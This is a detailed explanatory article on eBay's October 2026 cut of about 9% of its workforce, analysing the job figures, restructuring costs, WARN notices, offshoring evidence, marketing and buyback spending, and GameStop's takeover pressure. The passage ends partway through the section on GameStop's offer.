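# eBay's October 2026 job cuts and the part AI played in them

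## What eBay announced, and its earlier job cuts

On the evening of Tuesday 20 October 2026, Jamie Iannone, chief executive of the online marketplace eBay, told staff in a memo that the company would cut about 9% of its workforce. That amounts to 1,000 jobs or somewhat more. eBay had already announced on 26 February that it would cut about 800 jobs, or 6% of its workforce. When it announced the October cut, its sales were growing quickly and its share price was well above its January level.

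eBay, based in San Jose, California, runs websites and apps on which people and businesses sell new and second-hand goods. For the most part it never owns what changes hands. Sellers pay it fees, usually a percentage of the sale price, and many pay extra to advertise their listings. Two figures therefore describe the size of the business. Gross merchandise volume (GMV) is the total value of the goods sold through the marketplace, and revenue is the much smaller amount that eBay earns. For 2025 HCAMag's *eBay cuts 800 jobs, extending tech's long restructuring cycle* (2026) gives a GMV of $79.6 billion, up 7% on the year before, and revenue of $11.1 billion, up 8%. That works out at about 14 cents of revenue for each dollar of goods sold. Because the sellers hold the stock and send most of the parcels, a marketplace of this kind can handle more sales without hiring in proportion, so growth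 and job cuts are easier to combine at eBay than at a retailer with its own warehouses.

### From the memo to the confirmation

Reuters obtained Iannone's memo and reported it on Wednesday 21 October, and an eBay spokesperson confirmed the cut the same day. *eBay Cuts 9% Of Workforce In Second Major Round Of Layoffs* (Morton, 2026) is the source for the memo's timing. Liz Morton edits Value Added Resource, a news site about online selling, and got a separate statement from the company. Iannone had written that affected employees would hear in the coming days. By the time Morton's article appeared on Wednesday, anonymous posters on TheLayoff.com, a message board for employees, were already describing meetings with managers that had appeared in their calendars for that day. Anonymous posts are weak evidence, but these fit the memo's timetable. eBay's staff therefore knew for a day or more that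 roughly one in eleven of them would lose their jobs, but mostly did not know who.

eBay gave few details at this stage. The spokesperson put the number at around 1,000, while several news outlets printed 1,100, which is 9% of the 12,300 people eBay employed at the end of 2025. Morton reported that the company would not specify which teams or locations the cut affected, or whether it would move or refill any of the positions. A day later Tech Times UK's *eBay Axes 1,000 Jobs in 9% Staff Cull Despite Surging Stock* (2026) still had no breakdown by team, role or place.

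eBay announced the cuts eight days before it was due to publish its third-quarter results on 28 October. There had been little public sign that they were coming. Il Post's *L'azienda di e-commerce eBay eliminerà altri mille posti di lavoro* (2026) pointed out that job cuts had not come up when eBay presented its first- and second-quarter results.

### The reasons in the memo and the statement

In the passages of the memo that the press quoted, Iannone said that the strategy is working, that the opportunity ahead is significant, and that pursuing it "requires us to make thoughtful choices about where we focus and invest". Reuters summarised the purpose as simplifying operations and moving resources to the fastest-growing parts of the business. In a still more general statement to Morton, the spokesperson said the reductions would let eBay keep operating "from a position of strength" by aligning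 its teams and resources with its most important priorities. The French news agency AFP received nearly the same explanation.

The quoted passages of the memo and the quoted statements to Morton and AFP do not mention AI. Neither does the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's Arabic version of the Reuters report, *«إيباي» تعتزم تسريح 9 % من موظفيها لإعادة توجيه استثماراتها* (البيان, 2026). Any link between the October cut and AI has to be based on other evidence.

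The silence is only weak evidence against a connection, though, because the stated reasons are so broad. "Aligning resources with priorities" could describe closing weak projects, removing a layer of managers, moving work to a country where pay is lower, or needing fewer people because software now does part of the job. The wording does show that eBay presented the cut as a choice about where to spend money, made from a position of strength, rather than as a response to falling sales or a weak economy.

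eBay's shares rose about 1% in early trading on 21 October, according to Reuters figures that Tech Times UK reported. Shares often move that much on a day without news, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the decision. Before the announcement, the shares had gained nearly 40% in 2026, against about 12% for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Reuters partly credited eBay's push into authenticated luxury goods, collectibles and refurbished products, whose buyers will pay more. This gave some outside support to Iannone's claim that the strategy was working, but eBay did not tie the job cuts to any of those product categories.

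### Four rounds since 2023

The October cut was eBay's fourth round of layoffs in less than four years, all of them under Iannone.

| Announced | Jobs | Share of workforce | Main reason eBay gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | about 500 | 4% | The state of the economy |
| January 2024 | about 1,000 | 9% | Headcount and costs had outgrown the business |
| February 2026 | about 800 | 6% | Reinvestment, and a structure that fits the company's priorities |
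| October 2026 | 1,000 or somewhat more | 9% | Teams and resources that fit the company's priorities |

Free Press Journal's *Layoff wave* reported that Iannone cited the macroeconomic situation when he announced job cuts in February 2023, in a memo that eBay also submitted to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Iannone added that the changes would improve customers' end-to-end experience and support innovation across the platform.

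Eleven months later, chief executive Iannone blamed internal causes. "Our overall headcount and expenses have outpaced the growth of our business," he wrote in a letter to employees, quoted by Narayan (2024) in *eBay to slash 1,000 jobs, scale back contracts* for Reuters. In response, eBay planned to "align and consolidate certain teams" and use fewer contractors over the following months, so the total number of people who stopped working for it was probably higher than the 1,000 in the headlines. Michigan Public's *EBay to lay off 1,000 workers as tech job losses continue* (2024) tied the cut to a business slowdown then spreading through the technology industry.

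eBay's business results at the time support that explanation. Fortune (2024) reported that eBay had 132 million active buyers at the end of September 2023, 3% fewer than a year earlier, and had been losing market share to Amazon and Walmart for years. The company had also forecast revenue and profit far below what Wall Street expected. Retail Systems' *eBay to cut 9% of global workforce* quoted Iannone on "softening consumer trends" and "particular challenges in Europe". Much of the technology industry was in a similar position after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Fortune cited figures from Layoffs.fyi, which tracks job cuts in the industry, showing almost 11,000 cuts at more than 60 other technology companies in the first weeks of 2024.

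By February 2026 the explanation had changed. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *EBay Is Laying Off About 800 Workers, 6% of Global Workforce* (2026), eBay said it wanted to "reinvest across our business" and fit its structure to its strategic priorities. The company had recently agreed to buy Depop, a marketplace for second-hand clothes, and told the press it would keep hiring in key areas. HCAMag, a trade publication for personnel managers, took the hiring plan as a sign that eBay was moving jobs around more than shrinking. Some of those who lost their jobs described the changes less favorably. Value Added Resource's *eBay Layoffs Impact ~800 Employees as Company Moves More Positions Overseas* quoted a TheLayoff.com post in which one of them wrote that half the team had gone and that the roles were moving to India and Ireland.

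Eurofound (2026), the EU agency that keeps a database of large restructurings, recorded the 800 jobs cut in February as part of a realignment towards future priorities, including artificial intelligence. The eBay statement that Bloomberg quoted does not contain this description. It also concerns where the company wanted to invest, not whether AI took over the work of the people who left.

eBay's February and October 2026 statements are worded very similarly. Both describe aligning the organisation with strategic priorities, and neither blames a shortage of money. In his January 2024 letter, Iannone also wrote about aligning teams and said the company was "making progress against our strategy", but he admitted that eBay had more staff than its growth could justify. The 2026 statements don't include that admission.

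That admission would have been hard to repeat in October. *eBay 全球裁员 9%，约 1100 人受影响* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of AFP's report, puts eBay's growth at 3% in 2023, 8% in 2025 and 17% in the first half of 2026. eBay cut 9% of its workforce in 2024, after a year of slow growth, and another 9% in October 2026, during its fastest growth in this period. Slow growth can therefore explain the first cut but not the second.

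The earlier rounds do not seem to have left eBay with a much smaller workforce. The company cut about 500 jobs in February 2023, or 4% of its staff, which implies that it employed roughly 12,500 people at the time. At the end of 2025, after two rounds that removed about 1,500 jobs, it employed 12,300. The 2023 figure is rough because it comes from two rounded numbers, but it suggests that new hiring, and perhaps acquisitions, had replaced most of the jobs eBay cut. The February and October 2026 cuts total about 1,800 jobs, more than the 2023 and 2024 rounds combined.

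## The number of jobs, the cost and the timetable

In the memo, Iannone told staff that eBay would cut about 9% of its workforce, but didn't say how many jobs that was. Press reports put the number at about 1,000 or about 1,100, mainly because they started from different counts of eBay's workforce. Two days after the memo, eBay said the cuts would cost $130 million to $150 million and that it expected to mostly finish them by March 2027.

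### Why reports give two figures

The higher figure is an outside calculation. 信報財經新聞's *eBay精簡並加碼增長領域 擬裁員約9%* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper's summary of the Reuters report, bases it on the year-end headcount of 12,300, 9% of which is 1,107. That headcount predates the February cut of 800 jobs. Subtracting those jobs leaves about 11,500 people, and 9% of 11,500 is 1,035. A spokesperson could reasonably round that to "around 1,000", the figure eBay gave to Reuters and, according to 杨, to AFP. Betz (2026) also used it in *eBay to cut about 1,000 jobs in second round of layoffs* for Fox Business.

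A workforce of 11,500 also fits the 9% figure better than one of 12,300. A cut of 1,000 jobs is 8.7% of 11,500, which rounds to 9%, but 8.1% of 12,300, which rounds to 8%. Morton quoted a May interview in which Ryan Cohen, chief executive of the video game retailer GameStop and then a would-be buyer of eBay, said that eBay "does not require 11-and-a-half-thousand employees". Cohen may have reached that number by the same subtraction, so his remark is modest support at best.

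The 11,500 is only an estimate, because it assumes that nothing except the February cut changed the workforce. eBay said in February that it would keep hiring in key areas, and people resign from any company of this size. Some employees cut in February may also have stayed on the payroll for months while they worked out their notice. On 30 July eBay completed its purchase of Depop, whose staff then joined the group. It is unclear from the published statements whether the 9% includes them.

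Uncertainty about the size of the workforce makes little difference to the total. Each extra 100 people adds nine jobs to a 9% cut, so an error of 500 people would change the total by only 45. Rounding matters more, because "approximately 9%" could mean anything from 8.5% to 9.5%, or about 980 to 1,090 jobs in a workforce of 11,500. The two published figures therefore barely conflict. The company's is probably better, since eBay knows how many jobs it is cutting and Reuters worked from an old headcount.

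### The total for 2026

The February and October cuts total roughly 1,800 jobs, or 14.6% of the year-end 2025 workforce. Adding the two announced percentages, 6% and 9%, gives a similar figure of 15%, but this is partly by chance, because two errors nearly cancel. The 9% is a share of the staff who remained after February, and the 1,035 jobs in the second cut are only 8.4% of the year-end workforce. The 6% slightly understates the first cut, because 800 jobs out of 12,300 is closer to 6.5%.

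Adding the percentages from successive rounds of job cuts can overstate the total. The error is more obvious with larger cuts. A company that halves its staff twice still has a quarter of them, although the two percentages add up to 100%. It is safer to add up the jobs cut and divide by the workforce at the start.

The 15% figure also covers only the jobs eBay is removing. If nobody else joined or left, the workforce would fall from 12,300 to about 10,500, but hiring and the Depop staff will raise that number, as new staff did after the 2023 and 2024 cuts.

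### What eBay told investors

A company with shares listed in the US must file a Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when certain important things happen, normally within four business days, without waiting for its next quarterly report. One of these events is a decision to close operations or dismiss staff under a plan that will cost a material amount, meaning enough to matter to investors. Item 2.05 of the form sets out what the company must then disclose:

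- the date of the decision, the circumstances that led to it, and a description of the plan
- the date by which the company expects to finish
- an estimate of the total cost, and of each major type of cost, such as severance pay or ending a lease
- how much of the cost it will have to pay in cash

A company that cannot yet estimate the costs can file without them and amend the form later. The rule does not require it to give the number of jobs or name the teams and countries affected, so investors can learn the cost of a layoff well before employees can find out where the cuts will be.

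eBay filed on 22 October, two days after the memo. According to Morton (2026), in *eBay Q3 2026 Earnings*, the company estimated a restructuring charge (the one-off cost a company books for a reorganisation) of $130 million to $150 million, mainly for severance and employee benefits. It expected to book most of this in the fourth quarter, which ends on 31 December, and to have substantially completed the reductions by March 2027.

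The cut will therefore take about five months, even though eBay promised in its memo to tell affected employees within days. This gap is normal because most people work or receive pay through a notice period, and in many European countries an employer must consult staff representatives before it dismisses a large group. eBay can usually book the cost of severance before paying it, so most of the charge can fall in 2026 while some of the departures fall in 2027. eBay's headcount for the end of 2026 may still include some of the people who are leaving, so it may not show the full effect of the October cut.

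### The cost per job

The charge averages $130,000 to $150,000 per job if eBay is cutting 1,000 jobs, or $117,000 to $136,000 if the true number is 1,107. These averages don't show the typical severance payment, because the charge also covers benefits and perhaps some other costs, and payments can differ widely between senior and junior staff and between countries with different severance rules.

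The February cut offers a rough comparison. In its quarterly report for January to March 2026, eBay attributed most of a steep rise in general and administrative expenses to "$104 million of restructuring costs and executive bonuses", without separating the two. In its second-quarter results, eBay (2026) put the same item at $1 million for April to June and $105 million for the first half of the year.

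The February cut cost at most about $105 million, or $131,000 for each of the 800 jobs. That total includes the executives' bonuses, so the true cost is lower by that amount. If the bonuses came to $20 million, for example, the cut cost about $106,000 per job.

Based on the company's own job numbers, the October cut looks somewhat more expensive per person. This could be because the group had higher pay, longer service or more people in countries with generous severance. But the final count could also be nearer 1,100 than 1,000, which would remove much of the difference. The figures aren't precise enough to show which explanation is right.

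### How long the cut takes to pay for itself

Severance is a one-time cost, while the saving on pay recurs every year. The payback period is the time it takes for the saving to cover the cost. Calculating it requires assuming how much an average departing employee costs eBay in a year, so the calculation below is an illustration, not an estimate of eBay's actual savings.

Suppose that figure is $200,000, including salary, benefits, payroll taxes and shares. This seems plausible for eBay, whose share-based pay alone came to $182 million in the second quarter, or about $63,000 a year for each of 11,500 employees. Removing 1,000 jobs would then save $200 million a year, and the charge would pay for itself in eight or nine months. Other assumptions give other answers:

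| Assumed annual cost per employee | Annual saving from 1,000 jobs | Payback period |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100 million | 16 to 18 months |
| $150,000 | $150 million | 10 to 12 months |
| $200,000 | $200 million | 8 to 9 months |
| $250,000 | $250 million | 6 to 7 months |

The payback period starts when a person leaves the payroll, not when eBay announces the cut. The table also assumes that eBay does not replace the person. If eBay replaced a $200,000 employee with one who cost $80,000 in another country, the saving would be $120,000 and the payback period 13 to 15 months. Part of the saving is not cash, because eBay pays some wages in its own shares. If $60,000 of the $200,000 were shares, counting only the cash would lengthen the payback period to between 11 and 13 months, even with no replacement.

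Under most of these assumptions, eBay recovers the cost within about a year, so the charge alone was unlikely to deter it. A saving of $200 million a year would be only about 3% of annual operating expenses, based on the $3.3 billion reported for the first half of 2026. The saving probably won't all become profit, because eBay has said it wants to spend the money elsewhere in the business.

### How the charge appears in eBay's profits

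Like many US companies, eBay reports its profit in two ways. One follows generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard US rules, under which a restructuring charge reduces profit like any other expense. The other, which eBay calls non-GAAP and others often call adjusted earnings, leaves out items such as restructuring charges, share-based pay and some acquisition costs.

For January to March, the quarter that included the February charge, eBay (2026) reported net income of $512 million under GAAP and $760 million on the adjusted basis. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, was 19.8% under GAAP and 29.4% on the adjusted basis. Operating income was $296 million lower under GAAP. Restructuring and executive bonuses accounted for $104 million of that difference, a little over a third, and share-based pay for most of the rest.

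The October charge should have a similar effect on the fourth quarter. If eBay booked the whole charge in that quarter, and revenue matched the third quarter's $3.2 billion, the charge would lower the GAAP operating margin by between four and five percentage points and leave the adjusted margin unchanged. The charge probably contributed little or nothing to the 16% fall in third-quarter net income that Morton reported, because that quarter ended three weeks before the memo.

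The lower wage bill, by contrast, will raise both measures as soon as people leave. Someone who follows only adjusted earnings will therefore see the savings from the job cuts but not their cost. eBay excludes the charges because management does not believe they are "reflective of ongoing operating results". This reasoning has some merit, since a large one-off cost makes it harder to compare quarters. eBay also publishes the excluded amounts, so investors can include them in their own calculations.

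Leaving severance out of adjusted operating income makes more sense for a company that rarely reorganises. eBay has announced four rounds of layoffs since February 2023. It also recorded $55 million for restructuring and executive bonuses in the second quarter of 2025, a year in which it announced no round. Severance therefore starts to look like a regular cost of running the business. Counting it as one would have lowered eBay's adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026 by about 6%, from $1.8 billion to $1.7 billion.

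## Which jobs were cut, and where the work went

More is known about the February cut than about the October one, but published figures give locations for only about 320 of the 800 jobs cut in February, with 271 in California and about 50 in Dublin. eBay said in 2025 that it would move research and development jobs from Israel to India. The evidence that it moved American jobs abroad in 2026 is weaker and comes largely from employees' posts.

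### How outsiders learn which jobs go

In the US, the most detailed source on which jobs were cut is usually a WARN notice. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act requires larger employers to give employees, the state and the local government 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff or site closure. *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN)*, a guide from California's Employment Development Department (EDD), compares this law with the state's stricter one. In California, a workplace with at least 75 employees must give notice if it lays off 50 or more people within 30 days. The notice must list the affected job titles and the number of people in each.

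California's law covers many layoffs that the federal law does not. The federal law covers a layoff of 50 to 499 people only if they make up at least 33% of the full-time staff at a single site. A company could dismiss 100 of the 400 people in an office without filing anything, unless the state had a stricter rule. This matters for eBay because its cuts are spread over many offices. In February, according to Value Added Resource, employees in California, Oregon, Utah and Texas wrote on LinkedIn and Blind, an app for discussing workplaces anonymously, that they had lost their jobs.

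Job titles can show what kinds of work were cut. For the January 2024 round, EcommerceBytes' *eBay Layoffs Impact Category Managers, Software Engineers* listed 391 job losses in California, including about 132 software engineers and 12 people in the product category department, which sellers deal with. But a WARN notice doesn't have to explain why a job is being cut or who will do the work afterwards. Call centers are a partial exception, since California requires notice when an employer moves one abroad. Job titles can also be hard to get, because the lists that circulate online often leave them out and seeing the full letter may take a public records request.

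An employer in the EU that plans a large number of dismissals must consult staff representatives and notify a public authority, and the UK has similar requirements. In Ireland, the threshold for a workplace with 300 or more staff is 30 dismissals within 30 days. Authorities generally don't publish these notifications, so the figures tend to reach the public through the press. The Dublin figure for February comes from Eurofound's *eBay, Internal restructuring in World* (2026), an entry in a database that the agency compiles from national media and company websites, so it is not an independent check on what the press or eBay reported.

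In its public statements about both 2026 rounds of job cuts, eBay disclosed little beyond their overall size. Employees often report details sooner, including which teams have lost people, but each of them sees only a small part of the company. When they post anonymously, readers usually can't confirm that they worked at eBay.

### The February cut

| Place | Jobs cut | Where the figure comes from |
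|---|---|---|
| San Jose headquarters | 243 | WARN notice |
| San Francisco office | 28 | WARN notice |
| Dublin | about 50 | Press or company website, via Eurofound |
| Other or unknown | about 480 | What remains of the 800 |

The California figures appear in both CaliforniaWarn's *eBay Layoffs*, a page on a website that tracks the notices, and The Spokesman-Review's *eBay slashes hundreds of Bay Area jobs*. Some accounts wrongly put all 271 jobs at the San Jose headquarters. For example, scale.jobs' *eBay announces 6% workforce reduction amidst strategic acquisitions* gives 271 for San Jose and "an additional 28 roles" for San Francisco, counting the San Francisco jobs twice.

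Both notices are dated 25 February, the day before eBay announced the cut publicly, and both list 25 February as the date the layoffs took effect. They therefore gave no advance warning, despite the 60-day rule. An employer that doesn't give the full notice can owe its staff up to 60 days of back pay, and many companies pay it upfront. eBay may have done this, but the notice dates alone can't confirm it.

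Morton wrote that the February round included significant cuts to engineering, development, payments and finance positions at the California offices, but gave no numbers. The tracker CaliforniaWarn lists the departments as unknown, so its summary can't be used to check this description. Morton may well have drawn on the full notices, which should contain the job titles.

California accounted for about 34% of the February 2026 cuts (271 jobs), similar to its share of about 39% in January 2024 (391 jobs). The 2024 figure includes 110 remote workers in the state. At its San Jose and San Francisco offices alone, eBay cut 281 jobs in 2024 and 271 in February 2026, although the later round was smaller overall.

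Value Added Resource described the February cut as affecting mostly US employees, which is probably right. The 271 California jobs are a third of the total, and another 130 or so among the 480 jobs whose locations are unknown would make a majority. According to eBay's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the SEC, about 7,200 of its 12,300 employees worked in the US. Cutting the same proportion of jobs in every country would have removed about 470 American jobs out of 800, so a US majority would not show that eBay singled out its American staff.

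eBay seems to have cut a slightly smaller share of its staff in Ireland than it did worldwide. The 50 Dublin jobs were about 5% of its roughly 1,000 employees in the country, compared with 6.5% across the company. Both Irish numbers are round, so the difference may not be meaningful.

 

Notices can also overstate job losses, because California requires one when a site closes, even if nobody is dismissed. warnact-io's *eBay Layoffs*, on another tracking site, shows 469 affected workers in California for 2026. Of these, 198 come from a notice eBay filed in April because it was closing its San Francisco office on 30 September, when the lease ran out. Shopifreaks' *eBay is closing its San Francisco office* (2026) reported that eBay would reassign these workers, including software engineers and financial analysts, to its San Jose headquarters. More than two-fifths of the workers in the tracker's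 total were therefore due to keep their jobs.

### The October cut

Public reports include neither a California WARN notice for the October cut nor a figure for Ireland. eBay's initial statements also gave no numbers for Germany, the UK or any US state, perhaps partly because it still had to hold consultations in Europe.

eBay has very probably filed a layoff notice in California, or will before the cut is complete. The state requires one for 50 or more layoffs at one workplace, and the smaller February round cut 243 jobs at the San Jose headquarters alone. If California's share is again between 34% and 39%, the state would lose about 340 to 390 of 1,000 jobs. This estimate extrapolates from only two earlier rounds, and eBay could have chosen different teams this time.

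A new San Jose notice is better compared with February's combined figure of 271 for San Jose and San Francisco than with the 243 for San Jose alone. The San Francisco office was due to close three weeks before the October announcement, so its former staff would now count towards the San Jose headquarters.

### Evidence that work moved abroad

The clearest case of offshoring (moving work to employees in another country, usually one where pay is lower) is the closure in Israel. LayoffCheck's *eBay Layoffs*, a page on a layoff tracker, dates the announcement to late May 2025 and lists about 200 job cuts in Tel Aviv. Value Added Resource reported that eBay would close its research and development operations there by the first quarter of 2026, cutting more than 200 jobs. It also reported that eBay said the jobs would move to a new research and development hub in India.

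By that account, eBay itself said the work would go to India. The case provides little direct evidence about the 2026 cuts. The jobs left Israel, not the US, and Value Added Resource thought that most of the operation had wound down during 2025, so it can't explain much of the February total. But it does show that eBay was willing to move technical work to India and was setting up a place to do it.

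The most specific claim about the February cut is the anonymous TheLayoff.com post about roles moving to India and Ireland. The claim about India fits the plan for the new hub. The claim about Ireland is harder to judge because eBay was cutting about 50 jobs in Dublin at the same time, but it could still be accurate if eBay was adding other roles in Ireland. Morton also mentioned employees who said their jobs were moving overseas, but did not say how many there were or whether they had given their names.

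eBay's annual reports offer some firmer evidence. At the end of 2024, eBay employed about 11,500 people, 7,000 of them in the US. Subtracting the US staff from the total gives the number elsewhere:

| End of year | US | Other countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7,000 | 4,500 | 11,500 |
| 2025 | 7,200 | 5,100 | 12,300 |

In 2025 eBay's workforce grew by about 600 people (13%) outside the US and about 200 (3%) in the US. eBay's figures are approximate, but if it rounded each to the nearest hundred, its workforce grew by at least 400 abroad and at most 300 in the US. eBay was also closing its Israeli operation that year, so it must have added more than 600 people in other countries.

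eBay added a net 800 people in 2025, then cut 800 jobs in February. If the cut fell equally on every country and nothing else changed, eBay's total workforce would be the same size as at the end of 2024, with about 270 fewer people in the US and about 270 more elsewhere. The shift would be larger if the cut fell more heavily on the US.

This is good evidence that a growing share of eBay's workforce was outside the US, but it doesn't show that people abroad took over the jobs of those laid off. The annual reports don't specify which countries gained staff or what the new employees do. Some may serve foreign customers, since 51% of eBay's GMV in 2025 came from outside the US, and others may have joined through acquisitions. Shopifreaks reported that eBay's Canadian business had moved into a new Toronto office and was hiring to support eBay Live, its live shopping service. Such hiring adds to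 the foreign headcount without replacing anyone in California.

There is no comparable evidence yet for the October cut. eBay's annual report for 2026, due in early 2027, should show how the split of employees between the US and other countries has changed, although buying Depop, which is based in London, will raise the foreign total. Job advertisements would be a more direct test of offshoring. If eBay cut a particular kind of engineering job in San Jose and soon afterwards advertised the same job in India, that would be much stronger evidence than a change in the totals.

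## Where eBay is putting the money, and the pressure from GameStop

On the 28 October earnings call, eBay's chief financial officer, Peggy Alford, linked the October cut directly to investment. The accounts eBay published that day partly support this, as they show marketing costs rising much faster than revenue, partly because eBay was promoting Depop. But eBay was also spending several times more on buying back its own shares than the job cuts are likely to save. It was also under pressure from GameStop, the video game retailer. GameStop had offered to buy eBay in May, promised to cut $2 billion of annual costs and built up a stake of almost a tenth of the company. That pressure may have made the October cut larger or earlier, but it probably wasn't the main cause.

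### Higher sales, lower net income

From July to September 2026, eBay's GMV rose 15% from a year earlier to $23.2 billion, and its revenue rose 14% to $3.2 billion. But net income fell 16% to $501 million, and the GAAP operating margin fell from 20.3% to 19.2%, according to Morton, who drew on eBay's results release. eBay (2025) reported the earlier margin as 20.4%.

eBay's operating profit rose by around 7%, half as fast as revenue, so the fall in net income makes the business look weaker than it was. A margin of 19.2% on $3.2 billion of revenue is an operating profit of about $615 million. The same calculation gives about $575 million for the third quarter of 2025, when revenue was $2.82 billion according to RTTNews' *EBay Inc Q3 2025 Revenue Up 9% On Strong Performance* (2025). Net income fell because of items counted after operating profit, such as taxes, interest, and gains or losses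 on investments, which cutting staff does not address.

Disappointing sales did not prompt the cut either. GMV beat the top of eBay's forecast for the quarter by about $766 million, and management must have had a good idea of this by the time of the memo.

### Growth with and without acquisitions

Some of this growth came from buying other companies. The third quarter of 2026 includes two months of Depop's sales, and the third quarter of 2025 includes none. eBay has also bought Tise, a Norwegian second-hand marketplace. Leaving out acquisitions gives a better picture of how the older business is doing:

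| Measure | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Growth adjusted for exchange rates | Growth without acquisitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMV | $23.2 billion | 15% | 16% | 13% |
| Revenue | $3.2 billion | 14% | 13% | 11% |
| Active buyers | 147 million | 10% | n/a | 1% |

The older business was still growing faster than in 2025, when eBay's revenue rose 8%, but its growth was slowing. Without acquisitions, GMV growth fell from 14% in the second quarter to 13% in the third, and revenue growth fell from 14% to 11%.

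The difference is largest for active buyers. The total rose by 11 million in one quarter, but without Depop and Tise it stayed at 136 million. On the call, Brian Pitz, an analyst at BMO Capital Markets, asked what eBay would do to speed up buyer growth in its core marketplace. Alford replied that the number of US buyers had grown by 6% without acquisitions, while international results were weaker. She added that higher sales would take time to show up in the measure because it covers the previous 12 months.

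If sales grew 13% and the number of buyers grew 1%, the average buyer spent about 12% more. That growth is healthy, but it relies on people who already use eBay. Depop offers new and mostly young customers, whom the core marketplace has struggled to attract.

### Marketing, Depop and eBay Live

Sales and marketing expense rose 23% from a year earlier, or about $140 million, to $747 million. It went from roughly 21.5% of revenue to just over 23%. That increase in share is larger than the fall in the operating margin, so eBay's other costs combined must have grown slightly more slowly than revenue.

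The extra $140 million for marketing is about the same as the restructuring charge for the October cut, but eBay takes that charge only once. If marketing stays this far above its earlier level, eBay will spend an extra $560 million over a full year. At $200,000 per job, the October cut would save $200 million a year, a little over a third of the extra marketing spending.

Some increase in marketing is normal when sales are growing. If eBay's marketing costs had grown by 14%, in line with revenue, they would have risen by about $85 million. The other $55 million a quarter comes to $220 million a year, close to the $200 million saving. So the October cut may save about enough to pay for the marketing increase beyond that 14%. This comparison depends on the assumed cost per employee, and it doesn't show that eBay's managers made the same calculation.

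Some of the $140 million came from Depop's existing marketing budget, which became part of eBay's costs on 30 July, rather than from a decision to spend more. The fourth quarter will include three months of Depop's spending instead of two, so marketing costs could rise again even without a new campaign.

eBay is nonetheless putting more money behind Depop. Alford said that eBay was directing more marketing resources towards it, as reported for Fortune by Osmonbekov (2026), in *Gen Z's obsession with secondhand clothes is paying off for eBay*. By her account, more efficient marketing on the core marketplace made some of this possible. That can explain a shift of money from eBay's own advertising to Depop's, but not why the total went up by 23%.

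eBay paid about $1.4 billion in cash for Depop, or nearly $130 for each of its 11 million active buyers. Nearly 90% of the people who bought on Depop in 2025 were under 34. Its US sales volume more than doubled in the year to the third quarter, and Alford said it added almost three percentage points to the group's GMV growth. That is somewhat less than $600 million of sales in two months. The effect on revenue is smaller. Acquisitions added about two points to revenue growth, or something like $55 million in the quarter, although rounding means the true figure could be anywhere from about $30 million to $85 million.

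Depop also benefits from eBay's size. Iannone said eBay's rates with delivery companies had lowered Depop's shipping costs, and eBay was experimenting with showing Depop listings to its own shoppers. He described the two marketplaces as "a portfolio" in which investment goes to the opportunities with the strongest long-term returns. A company that invests this way can cut one team while expanding another, even when it is doing well overall.

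eBay Live, where sellers present goods on live video, is harder to trace in the accounts. Morton listed it with collectibles and sales by private individuals as one of the areas that led growth in the third quarter. eBay also told its sellers that Live was still growing, according to Morton (2026), in *eBay Winter 2026 Seller Check-In*. But Live is a service within eBay's marketplace, with no purchase price of its own. Its costs presumably fall under ordinary headings such as marketing and product development, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money from the job cuts might go there.

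### Share buybacks

eBay also gives a large amount of money to shareholders instead of investing it in growth. In the third quarter it spent $689 million buying back its own shares and paid $138 million in dividends. In a buyback, the company pays cash to shareholders who want to sell, and each remaining share then represents a slightly larger part of the business. Together, the buybacks and dividends came to $827 million, $78 million more than eBay's free cash flow, which is the cash left from running the business after investment in things like equipment. eBay planned to buy back about $2 billion of shares in 2026, ten times the $200 million that the October cut might save in a year.

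eBay therefore did not need the job cuts to pay for Depop's marketing. It could have covered the entire $140 million increase by buying back a fifth fewer shares. The claim that the cut frees up resources is true only if eBay treats its buybacks as fixed.

Companies often do treat them that way because wages and marketing are both operating expenses. An extra dollar of either lowers the operating margin, which investors watch closely, while buybacks don't affect it. A company that wants to spend more on marketing without letting its margin fall has to save on some other operating cost, and pay is one of the largest at a company like eBay. Saving $200 million a year would add about one and a half percentage points to eBay's margin, slightly more than it lost between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026.

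This is probably the best explanation of why eBay cut staff while it was growing. It had enough cash for its employees, marketing and buybacks, but it could not increase marketing spending this quickly and protect its margin without cutting something else. The timing also fits, because marketing costs had already risen by the time of the memo. At least part of the saving will therefore offset spending that was already under way, and only the rest can pay for new projects.

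### What Alford's explanation covers

On the call, Alford went a little further than the memo and the spokesperson's statements. In Morton's paraphrase, she directly linked the layoffs to freeing up resources for eBay's highest growth priorities. This makes it harder to read the October cut as only an attempt to raise profits, although profits would still rise if eBay spent less than it saved.

The paraphrase does not list the priorities, so it's unclear whether Alford had AI in mind. Seven weeks earlier, at Goldman Sachs in September, eBay had pitched investors on growth in Live, AI, sales by private individuals, advertising and Depop (Morton, 2026, *eBay Touts “New” Growth At Goldman Sachs*). That list probably hadn't changed much by late October, so some of the money may well be going to AI. Investing in AI would not mean that AI is doing the work of the people who left.

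Depop is the most likely to be one of the priorities because eBay's executives said they were moving resources to it. Advertising is plausibly another. eBay earned $575 million from its own advertising products in the third quarter, 16% more than a year earlier and nearly a fifth of its revenue.

### GameStop's offer

GameStop, a chain with about 1,600 US stores, started buying eBay shares on 4 February 2026. On Sunday 3 May it offered to buy all of eBay for $125 a share, or about $56 billion, in a press release reproduced in EcommerceBytes' *GameStop Bids for eBay* (2026). The offer was 46% above eBay's closing price on 4 February and, as Fortune (2026) reported, about 20% above its price on the last trading day before the offer. By then GameStop had a 5% economic stake in eBay, partly through derivatives, which are contracts whose value follows the share price. GameStop's chief executive,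 Ryan Cohen, would run the combined company if the deal went through.

The offer was unusual because GameStop was much smaller than eBay. eBay's market value was $46 billion, nearly four times GameStop's, according to PYMNTS's *GameStop Makes $55 Billion Bid to Acquire eBay*. GameStop proposed to pay half in cash and half in its own shares, or almost $28 billion of each.

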